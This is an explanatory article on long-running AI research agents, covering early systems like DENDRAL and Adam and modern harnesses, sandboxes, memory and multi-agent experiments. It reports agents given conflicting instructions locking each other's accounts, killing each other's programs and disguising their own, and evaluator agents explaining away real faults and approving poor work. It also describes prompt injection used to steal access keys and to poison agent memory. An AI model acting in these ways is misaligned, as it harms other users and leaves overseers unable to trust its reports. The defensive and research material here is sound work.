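# Long-running AI research agents and the automation of the scientific method

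## What is a long-running research agent, and which parts of the scientific method could it take over?

A long-running research agent is an AI system that works on a research problem for hours or days. It uses tools, keeps records and runs experiments, then uses the results to decide what to try next. Today's agents are built on language models and are only a few years old, but computer scientists and chemists began to automate pieces of scientific reasoning in 1965. In 2009, a team in Wales reported on a robot that chose and ran its own experiments on yeast.

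### The parts of an agent

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This training enables it to answer questions, draft plans and write code, but on its own it only produces text. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools in a loop and using the results to choose the next call. For example, it might run a program and use the output to choose what to do next. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop, carries out the tool calls and controls what input the model receives. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the harness as the layer that turns a stateless model, which retains nothing between calls, into an agent that can carry out long tasks.

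The model can take only a limited amount of text, its context window, into account at one time, and a run of several days produces far more than fits. Harnesses therefore often keep a session log, a complete record of the run stored outside the context window, so that the model can look up earlier text that is no longer in the window. The agent runs code and edits files in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Claude's developer Anthropic, treats the session log, the harness and the sandbox as separate components that can fail and restart independently. Some agents also have persistent memory, which is information they save in one session and can read in a later one.

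A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a result. It may be a proof checker, a software test, a laboratory assay or a person, and verifiers differ greatly in which errors they catch. An agent and a verifier together form the experiment-and-verify cycle, in which the agent proposes a change or a hypothesis and tests it, the verifier checks the result, and the agent records it and chooses the next test.

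When someone reports that "the AI" did a piece of research, it helps to ask which part of the system did what. Fu and colleagues distinguish between the model's abilities, the infrastructure that engineers build around it, and the code that the agent writes for itself as it works. People design the infrastructure, and it can contain a good deal of their scientific judgement, which is easy to overlook.

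### One cycle, step by step

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, described a small system called autoresearch. Its agent tries to improve the training of a small language model, which is separate from and much weaker than the model that drives the agent. The codebase guide *Autoresearch* describes the cycle the agent repeats, and one pass might go like this.

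The agent reads its instructions and guesses that the small model would learn better with ten layers. It edits the training program, saves that version, and runs the program for five minutes. The program then tests the trained model on held-out data, which is text not used in training. The score is in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of that text, so lower is better. If the score is the lowest so far, the agent keeps the edit and writes "keep" in a results file. If it isn't, the agent restores the old version and writes "discard". The whole pass takes five to seven minutes, and then the agent picks its next change.

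Karpathy let this run for about two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This speedup is stronger evidence than any score from the search itself, because the larger model played no part in selecting the changes. An agent that compares hundreds of variants on the same held-out text will keep some by luck, because the text is no longer properly held out once its scores guide the search. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19% gain after 37 overnight experiments on the company's internal data, a result that is harder for outsiders to assess.

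Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning of machine-learning systems that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. The two use a similar loop but generate proposals differently. AutoML mostly relies on random variation or evolutionary search within a space that people define, whereas the agent can read papers, review its earlier results and write any code. Karpathy thought the older methods could not compete with this at all, though Kahn's article reports no direct comparison.

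### The stages of scientific work

Autoresearch covers a fairly narrow part of what scientists do. Dividing scientific work into stages is always a bit artificial, since real projects return to earlier stages, but it makes it possible to say who did what.

| Stage | What an agent would have to do | Who did it in Karpathy's run |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Find something unknown, worth knowing and within reach of the available tools | Karpathy |
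| Forming a hypothesis | Propose an answer that could turn out to be wrong | The agent, as one code change at a time |
| Designing a test | Find an experiment that would come out differently if the hypothesis were false, with suitable controls | Karpathy fixed the time limit and the score; the agent chose what to vary |
| Running the test | Operate code, instruments or robots, and notice when something has broken | The agent and its harness |
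| Analysing the data | Tell a real effect from noise and from faults in the measurement | The agent, by reading one number |
| Deciding whether the claim is true | Weigh the result against rival explanations and earlier evidence | A keep-or-discard rule, then Karpathy's trial on a larger model |
| Having others accept it | Report enough for strangers to check the work, answer objections, and have someone take responsibility for errors | Karpathy and his readers |

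The agent could do its share of the work because Karpathy had narrowed the problem beforehand. It had one file to edit in a project of only 630 lines of code, one number to improve, and a fixed time for each run. Its instructions, in a plain text file, covered what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop.

In fields without such a number, the stages at the top and bottom of the table get much harder. To choose a question well, an agent needs some sense of what is already known in a field and what its researchers would want to find out. To get a claim accepted, it needs to convince other people, who may want to repeat the work and will want to hold someone responsible if the claim is wrong. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a December 2026 review of the field, Guo, Di and colleagues expect a division of labour along these lines, with AI doing large-scale exploration, execution and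 optimisation while people keep problem framing, critical judgement and accountability. The evidence for this forecast differs a lot from stage to stage.

### Improving a measure and explaining a result

Karpathy's agent found that certain changes lower a score. It did not have to find out why.

Suppose ten layers really do beat eight. Deeper models might learn this kind of text better in general, or only when training stops after five minutes. The extra layers might also happen to compensate for a badly chosen learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the model). Each explanation predicts the lower score that the agent saw. Telling them apart requires experiments for which they predict different results, such as training both versions for an hour or finding the best learning rate for each depth separately. These runs may well not improve the score, so an agent whose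 only goal is a lower score has little reason to try them. The hour-long run would also break its five-minute rule.

Optimisation is a search for the option $x$ with the best value of some measure $f(x)$, and finding a better value counts as success. Even so, the system may be reward hacking, which means scoring well without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. An explanation is a claim about what makes $f$ behave as it does. It has to do better than rival explanations and predict results in cases the search did not test.

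People often cite evidence of the first kind of success as evidence of the second. Karpathy was fairly careful about this distinction. He wrote that agents could work on "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", which is a claim about optimisation. His 700 experiments support that claim reasonably well for small training programs, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent could work out how a cell regulates its metabolism.

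Optimisation is still valuable, because a good prediction or a better material is useful whether or not anyone understands it, and a surprising one gives scientists something to explain. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that had resisted other methods for fifty years, although, as *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out, it predicted structures without explaining the mechanisms behind them.

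### DENDRAL: hypotheses without experiments

The earliest major attempt to automate scientific reasoning began at Stanford in 1965. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, wanted a real scientific problem on which to study how hypotheses arise from data. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist involved in NASA's search for life on Mars, had one from mass spectrometry. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and sorts them by mass, and a chemist then has to infer the structure of the whole molecule. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) defines the task as finding the structure that is the most plausible hypothesis given an organic molecule's mass spectrum.

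Their program, DENDRAL, worked in three steps, which Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) call plan-generate-test. A planner derived constraints from the spectrum, such as groups of atoms that the molecule must or must not contain. A generator then listed every structure that satisfied the constraints, each exactly once. A tester predicted each candidate's spectrum and rejected the candidates whose predicted spectra fitted the real one badly. Chemists could also enter constraints themselves. In one demonstration, the generator listed 47 structures for the formula C₁₂H₁₄O under about ten constraints, and a chemist would have had to narrow them down further.

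DENDRAL's power came from chemical knowledge that people had entered by hand. Specialists from the laboratory of Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry, worked with the programmers almost daily, and encoding the knowledge took thousands of hours. Lindsay and colleagues, who include Feigenbaum and Lederberg, acknowledge that, as a result, DENDRAL "finds only what it is looking for". It never proposed a structure on its list of forbidden fragments, however well that structure might have fitted the data. They also concede that working chemists made limited use of the program. A sister program, Meta-DENDRAL, inferred new fragmentation rules from known pairs of molecules and spectra, but neither program ran experiments.

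### Adam: a closed loop on yeast

Adam, which Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University commissioned at the end of 2005, ran its own experiments. The group called it a Robot Scientist. The usual term now is self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. Adam studied baker's yeast, in particular its "locally orphan" enzymes, which biologists know are present in yeast without knowing which gene encodes them.

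*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam's experimental loop. Adam's software searched a logical model of yeast metabolism for an enzyme with no known gene. It looked up genes that code for the same enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that the matching yeast gene encodes the enzyme. The software then deduced from the model that yeast without the gene should respond differently from ordinary yeast when certain nutrients are added to its food. Robot arms and liquid handlers grew many replicates of both strains with and without the nutrients, and instruments tracked each culture's cloudiness as a proxy for growth. Statistical software tested whether the difference was real, and the result could go back into the model for another round. Adam could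 start up to 1,000 such experiments a day, each lasting about four days.

Adam produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments confirmed 12 for which there was no earlier evidence. The human team tested three of its conclusions by hand with purified proteins and confirmed all three. The literature already contained strong evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses, but Adam had wrongly treated those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. The six hypotheses could therefore be checked against answers that Adam did not have.

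Adam got one of the 20 wrong when it concluded that a gene named YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase. Yeast without the gene did respond differently to the nutrients, and the statistical evidence was among the strongest in the set. But the gene is also known to encode part of a protein that regulates metabolism, and losing that regulator could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model did not include such regulation, so the software could not generate this other explanation. Sparkes and colleagues count the conclusion as an error, though they allow that the gene might do both jobs. More replicates would not have exposed the problem, because the prediction was correct and Adam had no second hypothesis to test it against.

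People had supplied the model of metabolism, the method for generating hypotheses, the collection of yeast strains and the analysis software, and had corrected conflicts in the model by hand before the run. According to the University of Cambridge, its biologists helped build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments. They also worked out why human scientists had missed these genes for so long. Several of the genes had near-duplicates with overlapping functions, which masks the effect of losing one, and some published descriptions were wrong. So the question, the form of the possible answers and the broader explanation came from people, and Adam did the steps in between. Sparkes and colleagues deny that this makes Adam a laboratory assistant, because assistants don't usually form hypotheses or decide how to test them. That seems fair, though Adam's hypotheses were all of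 one type.

### Eve: a search for drugs

Adam's successor, Eve, looked for compounds that might become drugs, mainly against tropical diseases. This is almost by definition an optimisation task. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes it as finding the best few compounds in a fixed collection, using a noisy test and as few trials as possible.

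Eve first screened part of its library one compound at a time, as in ordinary mass screening, and retested the promising compounds at several doses. It then fitted a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, and used the model to choose more compounds to test. It favoured compounds with high predicted activity and those whose predicted activity was very uncertain, so that the search would not settle too early on one chemical family. In a trial of the full process, Eve screened 4,800 compounds and then tested three rounds of 96 selected using the model.

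Williams and colleagues tested whether the learning saved money by simulating many more rounds, using stored results for the whole library of about 14,400 compounds in place of new experiments. They counted the savings from untested compounds and subtracted the cost of missed hits and of the extra rounds. In the example they show, for a malaria target, stopping after testing between a third and a half of the library was cheapest. This is decent evidence for the method, but it comes from a simulation with assumed costs.

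Eve's best-known finding is that TNP-470, a compound previously studied as a cancer treatment, blocks an enzyme called DHFR in a malaria parasite. Laboratory tests showed that the parasite's version of the enzyme is about 1,000 times as sensitive to the compound as the human version. The discovery came from screening and retesting a library of about 1,600 approved drugs without using a model to choose what to test, so it shouldn't be credited to Eve's learning loop.

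Williams and colleagues say that people defined the problem and engineered the tests, and that this "was the extent of human intellectual effort". The tests used yeast strains that carried either the parasite's enzyme or the human one, and a compound counted as a hit if it slowed the parasite version but spared the human one. This human work was substantial, since each test took someone about a month and people had to decide what would count as success before Eve started. They also had to start some of the programs between steps by hand. A 2026 system at Chalmers University of Technology builds on Eve's design.

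DENDRAL could express only hypotheses about molecular structures, Adam only links between genes and enzymes, and Eve only the activity of compounds. A language-model agent can propose any hypothesis that can be written in words or code, including the regulatory explanation that Adam's model could not represent. It can also propose many false ones. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that so many hypotheses could hold science back without reliable checks on a comparable scale.

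## What keeps an agent working for hours or days?

To keep an agent working for days, the harness has to run the loop, recover when a machine fails, and carry the work over when the context window fills up. Something also has to stop the agent from quitting early or accepting bad work. Most of the detailed public accounts come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the models, and most concern software, because agents can easily run and test code.

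### The tool loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains step by step how Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, works. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the sandbox permits, and the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. The request is text in a fixed format, such as the word "shell" followed by a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt, and sends everything back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of calls before the model produces a final message.

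The shell is the most general tool, because an agent can use it to write and run programs, search files, query a database or start a simulation. Codex also has a web search tool and a tool for updating a plan. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) explain in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that agents can save space in the context window by putting several tool calls into one program. For instance, to average 5,000 database records, an agent can write a program that fetches them all and returns only the average.

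The agent reaches other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for programs to describe the tools they offer and accept calls to them. A database, a weather service or a laboratory instrument can then work with any harness that supports the format. A typical request names a tool called "search" and passes it the query "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the version announced in July 2026, each request carries all the information needed to handle it, so any copy of the server can answer. A server that has to remember something between calls gives the model an identifier to send back later. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, four times the level at the start of the year.

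Long loops get expensive because the harness sends the whole history again at every step. If each call adds $k$ tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), then $n$ calls send

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 300 calls of 1,000 tokens each, the last prompt holds 300,000 tokens, but the harness has sent about 45 million. Caching avoids most of the repeated computation, provided that the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Even small changes break this. An early version of Codex listed its MCP tools in an inconsistent order, and the model had to process the history afresh.

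### When a sandbox dies or the harness crashes

Anthropic's hosted service for long runs, Managed Agents, originally kept the session log, the harness and the sandbox in one container, a packaged computing environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. Faults were also hard to diagnose, because a bug in the harness, a lost network message and a failed container all looked the same from outside, and engineers couldn't simply look inside a container that often held customers' data. Anthropic therefore moved the harness out of the sandbox and put the log outside both.

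Suppose a sandbox fails six hours into a run. The harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and expecting text back. This time it gets an error, which it passes to the model as the result of the call. If the model tries again, the harness can build a new sandbox from a standard recipe. The recipe restores only the starting state, so the agent presumably loses any files it had not saved elsewhere. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) describes a similar separation of harness and sandbox in the company's toolkit for building agents. The toolkit also takes snapshots, so a new sandbox can continue from the last checkpoint.

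A harness crash does less damage because the harness writes events to the log as it works and stores nothing essential itself. A new copy starts up, fetches the log by its session number and carries on from the last event. Anthropic's post does not discuss what happens if the harness crashes after a command has run but before the result reaches the log. The log then doesn't show whether the new copy should run the command again. This hardly matters if the command only reads a file, but it could matter a lot if it runs an experiment that uses up a sample.

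The separation also protects the passwords and access keys that an agent needs to reach private data or code. In the old design, these sat in the same container as the code the model wrote. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent would read, a technique called prompt injection, and get the agent to hand over its keys. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Engineers can issue keys with narrower permissions, but they then have to guess what an increasingly capable model could do with them.

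Managed Agents keeps access keys where the model's code can't read them. When the agent uses an MCP tool, a separate proxy program takes the key from a vault and makes the call. For code, the setup process connects the sandbox to the repository in advance, so the agent can save and fetch work without handling the key. This prevents key theft, but an agent that follows an injected instruction could still misuse a connection it is allowed to use.

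The new design is also faster. A session no longer waits for a sandbox it may never need, and the median delay before the model's first output fell by about 60%.

### From one context window to the next

Long runs are usually kept within the context window by compaction. Once the conversation passes a certain length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, often a summary written by the model. Summaries leave things out. In an example from *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026), a test failed, but the summary records only that the tests ran. In Managed Agents, the model can retrieve the original entry from the log, but it will do so only if something prompts it to check.

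Compaction was not enough for large projects. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an engineering post from November 2025, describes running Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop with instructions to build a copy of the claude.ai website. The agent tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context with a feature half built, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, the agent would start a new session, find many working features, and declare the job done.

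The engineers responded by using the first session for setup. The setup agent writes a progress file, a script that starts the application, and a list of features (over 200 in the claude.ai case). Each feature comes with steps for checking it, and the agent marks every feature as failing. It also makes the first commit, a saved version of the project in the version-control system Git.

Each later session starts with an empty context window and follows a routine that Prabaker and Wilson set out. The agent reads the progress file, starts the application and checks that it still works. It then picks one failing feature, builds it and tries it in a real web browser. If the feature works, the agent commits the code and marks the feature as passing. The feature list is in JSON, a structured data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a plain document. If an agent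 is about to stop early, the list shows which features are still failing.

The same approach works for some scientific computing. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, used it on a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The new solver was meant to agree with an established one, CLASS, to within 0.1%, and also to supply the gradients that make it faster to fit cosmological models to data. Mishra-Sharma, an Anthropic researcher who does not specialise in such solvers, set the goals and worked out the plan with Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote the program over a few days, tested it against CLASS and kept a progress file. Mishra-Sharma recommends that such files include failed approaches and the reasons they failed, since later sessions will otherwise try them again. (What else an agent should remember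 is a larger question.)

The solver came within 1% of CLASS across its main outputs but was not accurate enough in every regime for serious use. For a while the agent tested it at only one set of cosmological parameters, where many bugs would not show. It also spent hours on mistakes that a cosmologist would have spotted immediately. Even so, specialist groups have typically needed months or years to build comparable programs. Unlike someone doing new research, the agent could get the right answers from CLASS, which was a big advantage.

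### Separate agents for planning, building and checking

Agents asked to assess their own work tend to praise it, even when a person can see it is mediocre. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), an engineer at Anthropic divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator builds the application one feature at a time. An evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser, as a user would, and grades it.

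Before each stage of building, called a sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator objects to weak tests or missing cases, and the two exchange files until they agree. One agreement, for the level editor in a program for making video games, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then grades the work, and the generator has to fix it if any grade falls below its threshold.

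Martin argues for a separate evaluator because the builder's context window contains the assumptions and reasoning that led to the result, and an evaluator with its own window starts without them. But the evaluator is still a language model, and usually a generous judge. In early runs it found real faults, produced reasons why they were not serious, and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs, look for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrite its instructions several times, so a fair amount of the evaluator's rigour came from a person.

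The article gives times and costs for three runs:

| Task | Set-up | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-game maker | Opus 4.5, single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Looked plausible, but the game did not respond to the controls |
| Video-game maker | Opus 4.5, planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 | Playable, with rough physics and a wall the player could not pass |
| Music-production program | Opus 4.6, simplified three-agent harness | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 | Working arranger and mixer, with some features still crude |

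The first two rows do not prove that the three-agent design works, though they are often taken as proof. Each row is a single run, and the three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much and had a much more ambitious specification. A single agent given $200 and told to keep testing might have come much closer to the three-agent result, but the article does not include that comparison.

The faults the evaluator found are better evidence. In the game maker, it found that the rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only where the mouse drag started and ended. In the music program, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, a round later, that the record button captured no sound. Its three rounds of checking cost about $10 of the $124.70. But it could not hear the music, and Prabaker and Wilson report that the people who listened thought it was poor.

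### Parts that stop being useful

The harness for the music program was simpler because the model had improved. Every part of a harness is based on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and some of these assumptions become false within months.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks prematurely as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a behaviour engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, so they had the harness clear the context window completely and start a fresh agent with a handover file. When they ran the same harness on Opus 4.5, the behaviour had disappeared. The resets, which Anthropic called "dead weight", were no longer needed but still added delay and cost. Prabaker and Wilson place the change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the exact date is unclear.

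Opus 4.6 made the sprints unnecessary too. It built the first version of the music program in a continuous run of just over two hours. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator built an application with fewer features. The evaluator now checked the work after each long build, but it was a waste of money for tasks the model could already do reliably.

It was not obvious which parts of the harness could be removed. The engineer first cut it back drastically, but then could not match the earlier results or tell which missing part was to blame. Removing one part at a time worked better. Testing a new model in an old harness poses a similar problem, since a disappointing score may come from restrictions that only the previous model needed.

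### Sixteen agents write a compiler

Running several agents at once should save time if the work divides into independent pieces. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a very basic harness, in which a loop started a new session whenever an agent finished one and no agent was in charge.

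Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, in its own container. To claim a task, it added a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted its task file. Some agents had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or keeping the documentation up to date.

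Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. Agents work towards passing whatever tests they are given, so if a test is faulty, they solve the wrong problem. The tests also had to suit a language model, so they printed only a few lines, to save context, and wrote the details to a file. A fast option ran a sample of 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents have no sense of time and would otherwise spend hours running all of them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting changes that broke existing code.

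With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could fix something different. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was effectively one enormous task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in that selection, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling more of the files with GCC. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files.

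After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites. It still relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable program, were buggy. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but mostly failed, as new features and repairs often broke something else.

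This project depended on good test suites and a finished compiler to compare against. Mishra-Sharma's solver also had a reference program, but the work could not be split up in the same way. A small error early in the calculation shifts everything after it, so a single agent that traces the problem through every stage may do better than a team.

### How agents get in one another's way

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tests what happens when agents have to coordinate as equals. In one fairly successful experiment, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, while a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. They found 266 flaws, against 21 for agents that worked independently on assigned sections of code. However, the team used about four times as many tokens,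 and roughly half of its findings lay outside the assigned sections. Within those sections, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, which is a decent argument for using both.

Agents had more trouble when they depended on one another's work. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 teams each proposed around 900 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted, largely because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real sharing of code. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

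Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents shared a queue for computing jobs and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A research team built from copies of one model could similarly waste experiments by having many agents test the same idea.

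Conflicting instructions produced the worst behaviour. Anthropic told three agents each to translate the same program into a different language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and disguised their own programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the rest.

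Groups of agents also failed without any conflict. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were split among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running the other models in 17% to 36%. The agents could talk before they voted, but they often failed to mention facts that only they knew, or gave in once the others seemed to agree.

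## What should an agent remember, and does memory improve its research?

An agent that works for days learns, for example, which ideas failed, which measurements were noisy and which code is worth reusing. A harness can easily store all of this, but choosing what to show the agent again is harder because old material can mislead it. In experiments so far, memory has sped up agents' research more reliably than it has improved their final results.

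### Five places to keep experience

| Place | What it holds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | Everything the model can take into account now, including its own earlier reasoning | Limited in size, and lost when the session ends |
| Raw session log | The complete record of the run | Far too long to reread, so the agent has to know what to look for |
| Distilled notes | Findings, failures and plans that an agent has written up for later | May omit something important or get it wrong |
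| Reusable code and written skills | Working programs, and instructions for doing a kind of task | May not suit the next task |
| The model's weights | The numbers inside the model that training adjusts | Costly to change, and hard to inspect or correct |

People can read and edit what is stored in the first four places. *Rethinking Memory in LLM based Agents* (2025) distinguishes this kind of memory from what a model stores in its weights.

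An agent can also learn by changing its weights as it works. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had agents train on the text of their own runs. When an agent gets stuck, it can end up training on the same few phrases and going further off course, so the method gives repeated phrases less weight. It raised success rates by up to 5 percentage points on two benchmarks, one of simulated household tasks and one of software bugs, at up to 1.9 times the usual cost. The gains came mainly in models that could already do the tasks but went off course in long runs, so the training probably preserved existing skills rather than adding new ones.

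### Writing, revising and retrieving memories

In AI Engineer's *Memory Harnesses for Long-Running Research Agents* (2026), an account of a conference talk, Sakana AI researcher Stefania Druga describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. To write a memory, the agent or its harness saves something from the run, such as a decision and the reason for it.

Managing memories means merging duplicates and correcting old entries. If an agent discovers that a bug caused yesterday's best result but only adds a new note, the store holds two contradictory notes, and a later agent may find the wrong one. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists contradictory and outdated memories among the field's open problems, along with the security risk that text from a prompt injection ends up in an agent's notes and influences its later sessions. Recording where each memory came from makes injected text easier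 to find.

The harness has to select a few entries from a memory that may hold thousands. A common method converts each entry into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the entries closest in meaning to the current question. But the most similar entry isn't always the most useful. Druga also tested a ledger of the decisions an agent had made at each turn, ranked by priority.

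Druga's first test was a literature review in which many documents repeated a prominent scientific claim and one small item reported its retraction. All the documents fitted in the context window, and memory added cost without improving the answers. She then used 68 benchmark questions whose evidence had long since left the window. In one case, the answer appeared at step 124 and the question came at step 500. The ranked ledger did best on these questions, and it also beat a method that only decided whether to use memory. Even when she gave the model exactly the right memory, the model sometimes ignored it or still answered wrongly. These questions test whether a model can recover a fact, which is much easier than deciding what an old experiment implies for a new one.

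### Why a longer history can make an agent worse

Extra information can do harm because language models use long contexts unevenly and can miss an important line among thousands of others. Wang and colleagues observe that agents in long runs repeat exploration they have already done, retry actions that failed and lose strategies that used to work.

An agent's earlier reasoning can also keep it stuck on one approach. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of an agent on the same programming problem. The copies' final scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the weaker runs stayed behind even after much more computation. The researchers mapped the solutions by similarity of approach and found that each run had stayed mostly in one region, which they call an idea basin. Compaction did not get the agents out of these basins.

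Their remedy is to stop at intervals and start four new copies of the agent, which inherit its files but not its conversation. After a short trial, the best copy carries on. Over 13 tasks, this scored 0.78 on a common scale from 0 to 1, against 0.47 for a single run with the same budget. Some of that gain comes from keeping the best of four tries, so the researchers tested branching into copies and clearing the conversation separately on 11 of the tasks. A single run scored 0.45, branching alone 0.57, and the two together 0.71. Clearing the conversation alone scored 0.55, which is the important result here because those agents improved after losing information.

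*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which one run of a multi-agent system called CORAL continued to a billion tokens, although its last improvement came after 231 million. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions they made no tool calls. CORAL restarted stalled agents, but it restored the same conversation in which they had decided to stop.

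### Engram: an archive and a digest

*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh et al., 2026) describes Engram, an MIT system that runs a series of agents on one problem and passes on each agent's findings without its conversation. Each agent repeatedly states a hypothesis, writes code, tests it in a simulator and analyses the result until it decides to stop. It then saves all its code, logs and scores in an archive and adds a summary to a short research digest, covering what it tried, what it learned, what failed and what to try next. The next agent starts with an empty context window, reads the digest, and opens only the parts of the archive it needs.

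The main test was to copy a large dataset from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible within a time limit. Over ten runs of 100 simulations each, Engram's best plan per run cost $662 on average, and $625 in the best run, against $626 for a published design by human experts. These runs used OpenAI's o3 model and a prompt with a substantial hint, which was to treat the problem as mathematical optimisation and then approximate. With the newer GPT-5.2 and no hint, Engram found a different method that consistently cost about $622.

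Karimi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Set-up | Average best cost |
|---|---|
| One agent with tools | $902 |
| One agent that summarises its older context | $765 |
| A series of fresh agents that pass on only their best code | $700 |
| Engram, with digest and archive | $662 |

Most of the improvement over the single agent came from fresh context windows and inherited code. The digest and archive together saved a further $38, with more of the saving coming from the digest, though removing either made only a modest difference.

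One run shows how the digest might help. It began with a conventional routing method that cost $772. The next agent rewrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a form of optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers, and the cost rose to $1,104. A follow-up agent found "no opportunities" to improve it. The agent after that kept the idea but reduced the number of network links the program had to consider, and the cost fell to $644. One of Engram's developers argues in *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* that the digest made this possible because it recorded the reason for the attempt as well as its bad score. A search that keeps only high-scoring code would have dropped the idea at $1,104. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single run, and nobody can know what the last agent would have done without the digest.

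Engram beat the best published human design on eight of nine problems in computer systems. Its lead over other AI methods was sometimes tiny. On a problem about reordering database tables, it scored 0.721, while an earlier system that ran independent agents without shared notes scored 0.719.

### Several short sessions on one budget

Zhang and colleagues' system, SLA, lets agents keep less than Engram does. The harness stores all the candidate solutions and results, and no agent keeps its conversation from one call to the next. An Advisor reads a summary of the evidence and assigns experiments. Each Worker sees only its assignment, its current candidate and feedback on its last trial.

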